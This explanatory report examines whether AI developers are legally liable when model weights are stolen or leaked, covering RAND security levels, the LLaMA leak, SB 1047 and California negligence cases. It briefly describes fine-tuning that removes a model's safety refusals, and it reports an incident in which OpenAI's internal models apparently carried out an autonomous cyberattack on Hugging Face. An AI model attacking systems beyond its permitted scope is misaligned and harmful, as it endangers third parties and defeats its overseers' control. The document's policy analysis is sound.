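# Should AI developers be liable for harms caused by stolen or leaked model weights?

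## How model weights are stolen or leaked, and how foreseeable it is

A trained AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large file of numbers called weights, which determine what the model produces in response to any input. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model and alter it, so developers who want to keep control of a model store its weights on guarded servers and sell access to its outputs. If the weights get out anyway and somebody uses them to commit fraud or attack a power grid, the victims will have trouble collecting damages from the culprit, who may be abroad, penniless or unknown, but the developer is easier to find. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to secure their weights, but the governor vetoed it.

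The law has two main ways to hold a developer liable. Under negligence, the victim must show that the developer owed a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others), that it breached this duty, and that the victim suffered harm as a result. Reasonable care means the precautions a sensible person in the same position would take. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Foreseeability matters most in negligence, because a sensible person isn't expected to guard against what they couldn't have foreseen. Much of the dispute therefore depends on facts about how weights get out and who could have foreseen it.

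### What a copy gives its holder

Training an advanced AI model costs much more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Besides the weights, a thief needs only the computing power to run them and the model's architecture, the layout that engineers fix before training. RAND's researchers thought that a thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

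No one can recall model weights once others have copied them. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a motivated person can still get it from anyone who stored or re-hosted it. A company that finds a flaw in a model running on its own servers can fix it for every user at once, but anyone with a private copy can ignore the fix.

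Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the model's safeguards. Developers commonly screen inputs and outputs with separate filters, and they train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. A thief who takes only the weights leaves the filters behind. The trained refusals remain in the weights, but further training on a small set of examples, known as fine-tuning, can overwrite them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough. The same paper, which argues against restricting open models, notes that researchers also did this to OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, using the fine-tuning access that OpenAI offered. Closed models can therefore be vulnerable too, but a company that sells fine-tuning access can monitor its customers and cut them off.

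Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. A developer can therefore reduce the damage from a theft before it happens by deciding what the model learns. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists such filtering among its priorities for open models, alongside measures to make society more resilient, on the grounds that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public.

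How much a thief gains depends on what is already free to download. Closed models are on average more capable than open ones, so stolen closed weights could be worse than a deliberate release. But Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead. On that estimate, the extra danger from a stolen model is fairly short-lived, and a developer sued two years after a theft will surely argue that the attacker could have used another model.

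### Five ways weights get out

An outsider can break into the developer's systems and copy the weights, or an employee or contractor can copy them without permission. Both are theft, and security specialists call both exfiltration. A recipient whom the developer trusted with a copy can pass it on to the public, or staff can publish the weights by mistake. The developer can also publish them on purpose, which the industry calls an open-weight release, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. This report uses "leak" to mean weights becoming public through an authorised recipient, an insider or a mistake.

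The developer chooses to publish the weights only in an open-weight release, but it also affects the other four cases by deciding how many staff can read the file, how many copies exist, and whether customers may run the model on their own machines. Insiders deserve particular attention because they already have access that an outsider would have to gain. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes models that a company uses only in-house as high-value targets for theft, though outsiders would probably find them no easier to steal than a public product's weights.

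Distillation differs from weight theft, though the two are easy to confuse. In distillation, a rival collects a model's outputs and trains a different model on them, without obtaining the original's weights. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA had publicly alleged that Chinese AI companies do this to American models. Securing a developer's servers does little to prevent distillation, because the rival uses the access that the developer sells.

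### The LLaMA leak and the senators' letter

The best-known leak of model weights happened without a break-in. In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a language model with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers it had approved. Within days, the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it.

On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak of the company's LLaMA model. They wrote as the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). The senators pointed out that Meta had handed over the whole model when it could have kept it on its own servers and controlled access. Given the "seemingly minimal protections" around the release, they wrote, Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated" and must have expected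 abuse, yet it appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. They plainly suspected that Meta did not mind the leak, since they put "leak" in quotation marks and noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse After 'Leak'* (2023), a press release from Hawley's office, added that the company's vetting also appeared to have been minimal.

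The senators asked nine questions and wanted answers by 15 June. They asked:

- what assessment Meta had made, before release, of the chance that LLaMA would spread beyond its authorised recipients;
- how many researchers it had approved, by what criteria, and with what safeguards against onward copying;
- what it had done since to trace the model and limit the damage;
- whether it had considered giving researchers access through its own servers.

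A lawyer preparing a negligence claim would ask much the same questions, and "should have known" is the language of negligence. But the senators only demanded answers. They did not claim that Meta was legally liable to anyone, and they had little harm to point to. Their examples of actual use were automated Tinder conversations and a LLaMA-based Stanford chatbot that its makers withdrew after it gave incorrect and troubling answers. They wrote that it was "easy to imagine" criminals adopting the model for cybercrime.

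Open-source advocates responded quickly and rather heatedly. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, told VentureBeat that the letter threatened open research with an unspoken "or else". Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was building an open alternative to LLaMA, called the letter misguided and said that spammers had cheaper tools. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, made a more useful argument. He accepted that people could misuse LLaMA but considered its release an acceptable risk, because it was much smaller than the leading closed models and a better open model from the United Arab Emirates had already appeared. He thought little would have changed if Meta had never released LLaMA. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but at a staff meeting that week he reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI research".

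The senators had the stronger argument on whether the leak was predictable. Meta had sent complete copies of the weights to outsiders it could not supervise, and foreseeing a leak took no security expertise. Manning had the stronger argument on harm. Neither argument applies neatly to a company that secures its weights but has them stolen.

### What the security researchers expected

The main source for that case is RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts and a review of academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press coverage. It lists 38 routes by which an attacker might reach a model's weights, in nine categories that range from software weaknesses to bribery and physical intrusion. RAND included a route if there was evidence that someone had used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if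 several experts vouched for real cases that were not public. RAND also counted imitation of a model, so a few of the 38 routes do not involve copying the file.

Fourteen of the 32 interviewees worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Because people in the industry helped write the list, a developer in a liability case cannot easily dismiss it as outsiders' speculation.

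The researchers asked how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker and used the answers to define five security levels. Each level describes a system that can probably stop one class of attacker and all weaker classes.

| Security level | Attackers the defences can probably stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups with other priorities |
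| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | The most capable institutions in their top-priority operations | The strongest states, using their full resources |

RAND's security levels include keeping software up to date from level 1, with stricter requirements at levels 2 and 3. Protection against insiders begins only at level 3, and RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at level 2. The size of the weights helps the defender a little, because copying terabytes is easier to notice than copying a document. RAND warned against reading the levels as law, because they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

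The experts agreed on what weaker attackers can do and on the danger from insiders, but disagreed about the capabilities of states. Their forecasts are therefore firmest for the attackers that a company has the best chance of stopping on its own. Eight of the 38 attack routes were probably infeasible for any attacker below level 4.

By 2024, anyone building a leading model had ample written warning that its weights might be stolen, and not only from RAND. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, told VentureBeat it was "eminently plausible" that models would matter greatly to national security within two years (*Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*). *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) treats the theft of a powerful model's weights by a foreign actor as one of three emergencies the American government should plan for.

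### The record so far

Despite the warnings, Bengio and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented. No confirmed case appears to have surfaced between then and early December 2026. Leaks, however, have occurred. RAND counted one certain case, LLaMA, in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked permanently, and arguably a second, a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

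There have been serious break-ins at companies involved in AI. Bengio and colleagues mention an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, where developers share models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried out the attack. These intrusions are not confirmed thefts of closed weights, but the Hugging Face attack shows that AI models can themselves be attackers, which RAND's five classes of hackers, gangs and governments were not obviously designed to cover.

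Developers' security commitments vary widely. Some have promised to secure their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, roughly RAND's level 3, while others had made no public security commitment when Bengio and colleagues wrote. Outsiders can check these promises more easily than the security itself. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* story of 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) placed them below it. Anthropic disputed the characterisation and said that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable because the rating depends on internal controls, and the sources were also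 anonymous.

In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that sophisticated insiders and states using previously unknown software flaws were "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer had the level of security needed to stop such attackers.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom RAND had consulted for the 2024 study, told the *Financial Times* that AI companies could do much more on security and that government should require it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel about protecting research know-how, points out that a company can gather weights on secured servers, but can't do the same with ideas in its employees' heads. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks securing weights against the strongest adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. Bengio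 and colleagues take a middle position that seems right. They say developers could make some improvements fairly quickly, but securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years, and private companies lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments hold.

### What "foreseeable" can mean here

Whether an event is foreseeable depends on how broadly it is described. No developer could claim to be surprised that someone would try to steal the weights of a leading model. Specialists predicted such attempts, legislators wrote bills about them, and the companies pay security teams to prevent them.

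RAND's levels allow a narrower description that specifies both the attacker and the defences. A company at level 2 should expect that a capable criminal gang or a disgruntled employee could get through, and a company at level 3 should expect that a determined intelligence service could. This still forecasts only a kind of attack, but it is specific enough for a company to know which weakness to fix.

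The narrowest description covers a later holder of the weights using them for a particular crime. Nobody has a record of how stolen weights have been used, so the available evidence concerns AI models in general. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies which indicate that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. It takes only a small inference to expect that some of them would use a stolen model the same way. The senators' phrase "easy to imagine" fairly described this as an inference.

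The absence of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay inside a system for years before anyone finds them, and many of the national security experts in the study said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. Developers also have commercial reasons not to disclose a theft.

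The missing cases make it hard to decide what care was reasonable, because without them no one can calculate how often weights are stolen or leaked. No expert can tell a jury whether a developer at level 3 faces a one per cent or a thirty per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year, and the amount a sensible company would spend on prevention depends heavily on that chance. RAND's feasibility scores cannot supply the figure, because they are rounded expert opinion on a scale of one to five and assume that the victim is an average technology company with only basic defences. Such forecasts can show that a developer should have done something to protect its weights, but they are much weaker evidence of how much it should have done.

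A company that names attackers it cannot stop, as Anthropic does with those it calls "out of scope," has foreseen them, so it could hardly plead ignorance after a theft. But if no developer could have stopped the attack, a victim will struggle to show which reasonable precaution was missing. This is easier to show when an intruder exploits a known flaw that the developer never patched, because patching is a cheap and familiar precaution. Even then, a court may treat the thief's crime as a superseding cause, a later act that ends the developer's responsibility.

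## Would SB 1047 have made developers liable for theft?

SB 1047 would have made developers liable for securing their weights badly, but not for every theft. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. According to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the final text 30 to 9 the next day. The governor vetoed that text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). No court has interpreted it, so any reading is partly guesswork.

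A hypothetical case shows how the provisions fit together. A developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a model, using more than 10^26 operations. Someone copies the weights before the developer releases the model. Someone else later obtains them and uses them in a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, causing $800 million of damage. In version A, the thief exploits a known flaw that the developer left unpatched. In version B, a state intelligence service defeats strong security. In both versions, the bill is in force and the events all happen after 1 January 2026, when its main penalties would have begun.

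The bill would have applied to "covered models", which until 2027 would mainly have been models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The model in the test case clearly qualifies.

### The duty to secure the weights

Before training began, the developer would have had to put in place "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification (§ 22603(a)(1)). These had to suit the model's risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", which the bill defined as adversaries with sophisticated expertise and significant resources who might combine hacking with deception or physical intrusion. An intelligence service fits that definition, so the developer would have had to plan for attacks by states. But the bill required only reasonable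 protections against them, not a guarantee of keeping them out.

The bill would also have required the developer to report any "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred (§ 22603(g)). Theft and inadvertent release of weights both counted if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm (§ 22602(c)). The definition did not require the developer to be at fault, though Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) interpreted it that way in *Guide to SB 1047*, a favourable analysis of the bill. A blameless developer in version B would therefore have had to report the theft too.

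"Critical harm" included at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also excluded harm unless the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model caused or materially enabled it (§ 22602(g)(2)(C)). The word "storage" matters for theft because a developer can enable harm by storing weights carelessly, even if it never releases them.

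The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide that supporters circulated, explains that this exclusion depends on whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. A developer could therefore have argued that a freely available model would have served the attacker just as well.

That defence would not have defeated the whole case, however. Neither the security clause nor the main penalty clause mentions critical harm. If bad security led to a theft and the thief did $50 million of damage, the Attorney General could still have sought a penalty.

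### Copies outside the developer's control

An unmodified stolen copy was a "covered model derivative" under the bill, but the security clause covered only derivatives that the developer controlled. A developer could violate that clause by guarding its weights poorly before the theft, but afterwards it had no duty to secure the thief's copy or shut it down. Wiener wrote in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), addressed to Representative Zoe Lofgren, that the shutdown duty for open models likewise ended once a model left the developer's possession.

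Other duties applied only if the developer used or released the model. Before doing so, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to install safeguards (§ 22603(b)), and it could not go ahead if the risk remained unreasonable (§ 22603(c)). In the test case the weights got out before release, so these duties would not have applied unless the developer was already using the model in-house for something other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. Using it to write the company's software would probably have counted.

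Under SB 1047, releasing a model included making it available for "foreseeably public" use. That phrase would probably have covered a limited research release like LLaMA's, because Meta could foresee that recipients would pass on the weights.

A broader duty, which applied from the start, required developers to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" to stop covered models and their derivatives from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm (§ 22603(a)(8)). This clause was not limited to copies under the developer's control, so the Attorney General might have argued that a developer who expected theft should have removed dangerous material from the training data, and was at fault for not doing so even if its security was excellent. Bengio and colleagues describe removing such material as an effective defence against later tampering.

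Read literally, the bill's definitions omitted some fine-tuned copies of a stolen model. Under § 22602(f)(3), a fine-tuned copy was a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. If the fine-tuning exceeded both figures, the result was a new covered model and the fine-tuner became its developer. A thief who removed the model's refusals with a few minutes of cheap fine-tuning would therefore have held neither a derivative nor a new covered model.

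Supporters read it differently. Their summary describes a derivative as any copy or modified version, and Mowshowitz wrote that the original developer stayed responsible for fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million. Legislators almost certainly intended this. The June draft in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, has the same clause without a dollar figure, so the $10 million condition looks like a later drafting mistake. A court could have avoided that result by treating the altered copy as still the original covered model. In any case, the mistake would not have protected a developer from a penalty for bad security, because that penalty did not depend on how the thief's copy was classified.

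### What the Attorney General could have recovered

Only the Attorney General could have sued under SB 1047. The penalty would have been up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for any later one (§ 22606). These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property, or "theft or misappropriation of property", or created an imminent risk to public safety. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, punitive damages and legal fees, as well as a court order to change the developer's conduct even if no harm had occurred.

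Since weights are valuable property, the Attorney General might even have argued that their theft alone was enough for a penalty, before anyone used the model. The bill's wording allows this argument, though it would be odd to fine a company for causing the theft of its own property.

To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered four things:

- the quality of its written safety and security protocol;
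- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks of critical harm.

Under the bill, these factors would have been "relevant but not conclusive". The comparison with other developers could have helped the defendant considerably, because a company with mediocre security looks better when its competitors are no more secure.

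Victims could still have brought their own suits under existing law, which the bill expressly preserved (§ 22608). It is less clear whether they would have received any damages the Attorney General won. The June committee analysis describes damages for "persons aggrieved", but the final text provides only for "monetary damages". Penalties would have gone to a state law-enforcement fund.

In version A, the Attorney General would have had a strong case. Even RAND's lowest security level includes keeping software up to date, and a developer that spends $200 million on computing power can afford to do that. The penalty for a first violation would have been up to $20 million. If the developer had also concealed the theft, and a prompt warning would have prevented some of the damage, the Attorney General could have sought up to $60 million for that second violation.

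Both sums are much smaller than the $800 million of damage, so the claim for damages would have mattered far more. Punitive damages would have been harder to win, because California's Civil Code allows them only for malice, oppression or fraud. The Attorney General would also have had to show that the unpatched flaw caused the harm. The bill did not specify whether the crimes of the thief and the attacker would break the chain of causation.

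In version B, a developer with reasonable protections would not have been liable under the security clause, however large the damage. The dispute would have been over what counted as reasonable against an intelligence service. A developer that had prepared for such an attack and matched or exceeded its competitors' security would have had a good defence. A developer that had declared state attackers "out of scope", as Anthropic did for some of them in 2026, would have had difficulty showing that it had complied, because the clause required protection against advanced persistent threats.

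### What supporters promised

Wiener consistently said that developers would be liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, published on 20 May 2024, he wrote that he had rejected both automatic liability for damage and a right for members of the public to sue. He said developers would have to take reasonable steps to reduce risk, because eliminating it was impossible. Mowshowitz agreed that a harmful event alone would not make a developer liable. He also argued that reasonable care was the best standard available, since the alternatives were strict liability or a rigid government checklist. The bill's final text supports them both on these points.

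The final bill let the Attorney General sue without a catastrophe. A developer could face a penalty after ordinary property damage or when a risk was imminent, and a court order even earlier. Wiener overstated the limits on these suits in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), a letter of 1 July to two prominent investors in start-ups. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer failed to test its model or reduce catastrophic risk and "if a catastrophe then occurs".

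The claim did not match the June draft either. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described remedies available after harm or an imminent risk, and a civil penalty without that condition. Wiener's own May letter had mentioned imminent threats. The difference matters for theft because a stolen model might pose an imminent risk long before anyone uses it.

### What critics attacked

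Most critics worried about liability for what strangers do with a model after its developer releases it. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm also known as a16z, wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill created new civil liability "well beyond existing tort law". The firm listed cybersecurity among the bill's expensive obligations but raised no objection about stolen weights. Its closest point was that hackers could exploit the shutdown mechanism.

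Andreessen Horowitz also argued that existing liability was narrower than Wiener suggested, because contracts between developers and users often block negligence claims for purely financial losses. This is a fair point about claims by customers, but such contracts do little to protect a developer whose weights were stolen, because the owner of the power grid in the test case never signed one.

The California Chamber of Commerce argued, in a passage that the Assembly committee quoted, that "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm", since a developer could not foresee or block every use of its model. The Chamber was discussing open models, but its principle would protect a developer even more strongly from liability for harm done by a thief. The principle is too broad, because a developer that cannot foresee every use of a stolen model may still be able to prevent the theft,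 for example by patching a server.

Other prominent opponents focused on open models and innovation. Judging by Wiener's reply to her, Lofgren objected to the bill's focus on hypothetical dangers, its reliance on unfinished standards and its shutdown provision, but not to liability for theft. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, warned legislators that the bill would endanger open-source models and rely on standards that did not exist, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng also objected to holding a model's maker responsible for other people's misuse.

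*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), an article from the research company Answer.AI, criticised the bill for using "deploy" and "release" without defining them. This matters for theft because a developer whose weights are stolen has not released them in any ordinary sense. Later drafts helped by basing the main duties on making a model "available" for use, but the final text still did not define "release".

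### Which version they were reading

The bill changed a good deal over the summer, and some criticisms were out of date by the time it passed. The 5 June draft required "appropriate" security and explicitly mentioned theft and the escape of weights from the developer's custody. Later that month the Assembly committee removed the mention of theft. This probably had little effect, because the clause still covered unauthorised access, and theft remained a reportable incident.

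Through July, the bill also required a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Andreessen Horowitz complained, with some justification, that the draft's only explanation of "reasonable assurance" was that it did not require certainty.

The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, and added "reasonable" to the security clause. They also limited the main penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. Mowshowitz credited the AI company Anthropic with many of these changes. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the amended text to 19 August and lists one more amendment on 22 August, which LexBlog said appeared to change only the membership of a new oversight board.

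| Text | Security clause | Standard for avoiding dangerous models | Critics for whom this was the latest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | "Appropriate" protections; mentions theft of weights | Reasonable assurance | California Chamber of Commerce; *What policy makers need to know about AI* |
| 20 June and 3 July | "Appropriate" protections; no explicit mention of theft | Reasonable assurance | Andreessen Horowitz; Lofgren |
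| 19 August | "Reasonable" protections that are also "appropriate" | Reasonable care | Opponents who urged a veto |

The earlier drafts of the security clause did not impose strict liability for theft either, because they required only protections appropriate to the risk. But a hostile reader could have taken "protections to prevent unauthorized access" to mean protections that succeeded. Adding "reasonable" in August made that reading very hard to defend.

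### Judging security after a theft

The August amendments did not remove a more direct objection to the security clause. A patient, well-funded intruder will eventually get into almost any network, because software has flaws and employees make mistakes. Investigators will then look for someone to blame and will probably choose the AI developer. The company that sold it faulty security software may escape, since software licences commonly disclaim liability. Even the bill's annual audit could have created an opening for intruders, because employees tend to trust an email attachment from their own auditor.

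SB 1047 would have penalised developers for inadequate protection, so a developer with reasonable protections would have committed no violation even if someone stole its model weights. Large developers can also negotiate better terms with their suppliers or buy insurance, and insurers would have a reason to insist on good security.

This answers the objection that the bill would have imposed strict liability, but not the worry that courts would judge developers in hindsight. After any successful intrusion, an expert can identify a precaution that would have stopped it, and it usually looks cheap. A court that has just heard about $800 million of damage may overlook how many other precautions seemed equally urgent before the intrusion.

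The bill would have given developers some protection. The written protocol and the audits would have recorded what the developer knew and did before the theft, and the comparison with other developers would have discouraged a court from demanding security that no developer had. But the same records could have hurt a developer. Auditors would have had to list any failures to comply, and each year a senior executive would have had to sign an assessment of the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm. A candid executive who wrote that a foreign intelligence service might steal the weights would have given the Attorney General proof that the company foresaw such a theft.

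Courts face the same problem of hindsight whenever they judge care after an accident, but they still apply negligence. The problem is worse for stolen weights because a court would have no record of past thefts to go by. Hindsight would hardly have mattered in version A, since the developer knew about the flaw and could have fixed it cheaply, but it could have decided the outcome in version B.

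## Does the thief's crime relieve the developer under negligence law?

The theft would probably not relieve a careless developer of liability, but the developer would have a stronger argument that the later attack on the power grid does. SB 1047 never took effect, so the grid's owner in the test case would have to sue under California's ordinary negligence law. Because there is no confirmed theft of model weights, lawyers on both sides would have to argue from older cases about stolen vehicles, explosives and personal data.

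The owner would need to establish four things:

- the developer owed it a duty of care, although the two had never dealt with each other;
- the developer's security fell short of reasonable care;
- better security would have prevented the damage;
- the crimes in between do not break the chain of responsibility.

Two crimes come in between, and a court could hold the developer responsible for the theft and still balk at the attack.

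### A duty to strangers

Under the broad rule in section 1714 of California's Civil Code, which dates from 1872, people are responsible for injuries they cause by a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), the state's Supreme Court said judges should make exceptions only where public policy clearly supports them. In that case, a guest had severed tendons in his hand on a cracked tap handle that his host knew about. The court listed the main considerations: how foreseeable the harm was, how certain the injury was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, how blameworthy that conduct was, whether liability would prevent future harm, what burden it would place on the defendant and the community, and whether affordable insurance was available.

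Several of these factors favour the grid's owner. The damage is certain, developers expect people to try to steal their weights, and liability would encourage better security. The owner's case is weaker on the connection between the developer's conduct and the damage, because two sets of criminals acted in between. Insurance is hard to assess because insurers have no record of past thefts to base prices on.

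A judge decides whether a duty exists, while a jury usually decides whether the defendant was careless. A ruling that developers owe strangers no duty would therefore end the case before a jury heard about the unpatched flaw. Sugarman (2020), in *Justice Roger J. Traynor, Pragmatism, and the Current California Supreme Court*, calls the court's reliance on Peters's factors misguided because it encourages judges to rule that a defendant owed no duty when the defendant was simply careful enough. The difference would matter a good deal in a weights case because a finding that one developer took reasonable care, unlike a no-duty ruling, leaves the next victim free to sue a less careful developer.

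The broad rule narrows when a third party does the harm. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), three taekwondo athletes sued their sport's governing body and the US Olympic Committee for failing to protect them from sexual abuse by their coach. Justice Kruger set out two steps for such claims. The court first looks for a special relationship, or some other circumstance, that obliges the defendant to protect the victim. If it finds one, it uses Peters's factors to decide whether policy reasons justify limiting that duty, but the factors can't create a duty to protect by themselves.

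A special relationship exists when the victim has a right to expect the defendant's protection, as a hotel guest does, or when the defendant has control over the wrongdoer, as an employer does over staff. The developer had no such relationship with the grid's owner or with an outside hacker. If an employee had stolen the weights, the grid's owner would have a stronger argument that one existed.

But Kruger also made clear that a defendant keeps its ordinary duty of care when its own conduct has increased the risk. The grid's owner would argue that the developer increased the risk by building something dangerous and storing it carelessly. The developer would reply that the weights harmed nobody while on its servers, and that the owner is really demanding protection from criminals. Kruger's opinion helps the owner because it favours looking at a defendant's conduct as a whole instead of isolating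 what it failed to do.

### Stolen cars, trucks and a bulldozer

California courts have considered much the same question about stolen cars. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), Mrs Stanley left the key in the ignition of her car on a San Francisco street, and a thief drove off and hit a motorcyclist. Justice Traynor held that she owed the motorcyclist no duty to keep the car from a thief, even if she should have foreseen the theft. He reasoned that an owner may lend a car to anyone she has no reason to think is an incompetent driver, and that leaving the key in it creates less risk than lending it because the theft may never happen.

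A developer could argue that if one company may lawfully publish its model, it seems odd to hold another liable for guarding its own model poorly. But the comparison works only if publishing the stolen model would have been reasonable. That is doubtful for a model that can help cause $800 million of damage to a power grid, and a developer that withheld its weights for safety reasons has largely conceded that publishing them would have been unreasonable.

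A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), Traynor reached the opposite result. Contractors had left two 26-ton bulldozers overnight on a mesa in San Diego County. Three young men who had been drinking could not start the one with a proper lock, so they took the other. When they could not stop it, they jumped off and left it moving toward a canyon. It crossed a freeway and went through a house, seriously injuring the people inside. Traynor held that the contractors had a duty to guard against this because the danger was extreme, they knew that curious people climbed on the machines, and a simple lock would have been enough.

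In *Hergenrether v. East* (1964), two roofers left a two-ton truck overnight in a run-down part of Redding, unlocked and with the key in the ignition. An unidentified thief drove it into an oncoming car. The court held that the roofers had a duty of care, which can arise when special circumstances raise the foreseeable risk, make serious injury more likely or make prevention easier. *Kiick v. Levias* (1980) listed other examples, including a car park where attendants left keys in the cars despite earlier thefts. In *Palma v. U.S. Industrial Fasteners, Inc.* (1984), a former employee took a truck from a company's unfenced lot. The court sent the claim to trial because witnesses disagreed about whether the company left its trucks locked.

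The weights of a leading model are more like the bulldozer than Mrs Stanley's car, because few companies have such models, the possible damage is enormous, and in version A the missing precaution was a routine patch. A court that followed Peek would probably recognise a duty to guard the weights. But the person who attacked the grid meant to hurt people, unlike the thieves in these cases, who injured people through bad driving or by losing control of a machine.

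### How much security is reasonable

American judges and scholars often explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. Under the formula, a defendant should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, which is the reduction in the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Peek similarly compared the risk and severity of an accident with the effort of preventing it.

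Suppose a developer could cut the yearly chance of theft by 1.5 percentage points by spending another $30 million a year on security, and that one theft in ten leads to serious harm. The spending would then cut the yearly chance of serious harm by 0.15 percentage points. If the harm would be $800 million, as in the test case, the expected saving is $1.2 million a year, and the developer can reasonably decline to spend the $30 million. If the harm would be $100 billion, the expected saving is $150 million a year, and the developer should spend the money. The expected saving equals the cost when the harm is $20 billion.

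A developer can't know in advance which kind of harm a theft would cause, so it has to average over the possibilities. On these invented figures, about one harmful theft in five would have to be a $100 billion disaster, with the rest like the grid attack, for the extra security to be worth buying. To show that the developer should have spent the $30 million, the grid's owner would therefore have to persuade a jury that a catastrophe far larger than the one that happened was likely enough to justify the spending.

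A patch is much easier to justify. If it costs $50,000 to test and install, and cuts the year's chance of theft by only a tenth of a percentage point, the expected saving is $800,000 even at $800 million of harm. The developer in version A would therefore have been careless on quite modest assumptions. In version B, the owner would have to name a precaution that the developer lacked, that an intelligence service could not have worked around, and that was worth its cost. Showing that a more secure system was technically possible would not be enough.

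### Proving that the lapse mattered

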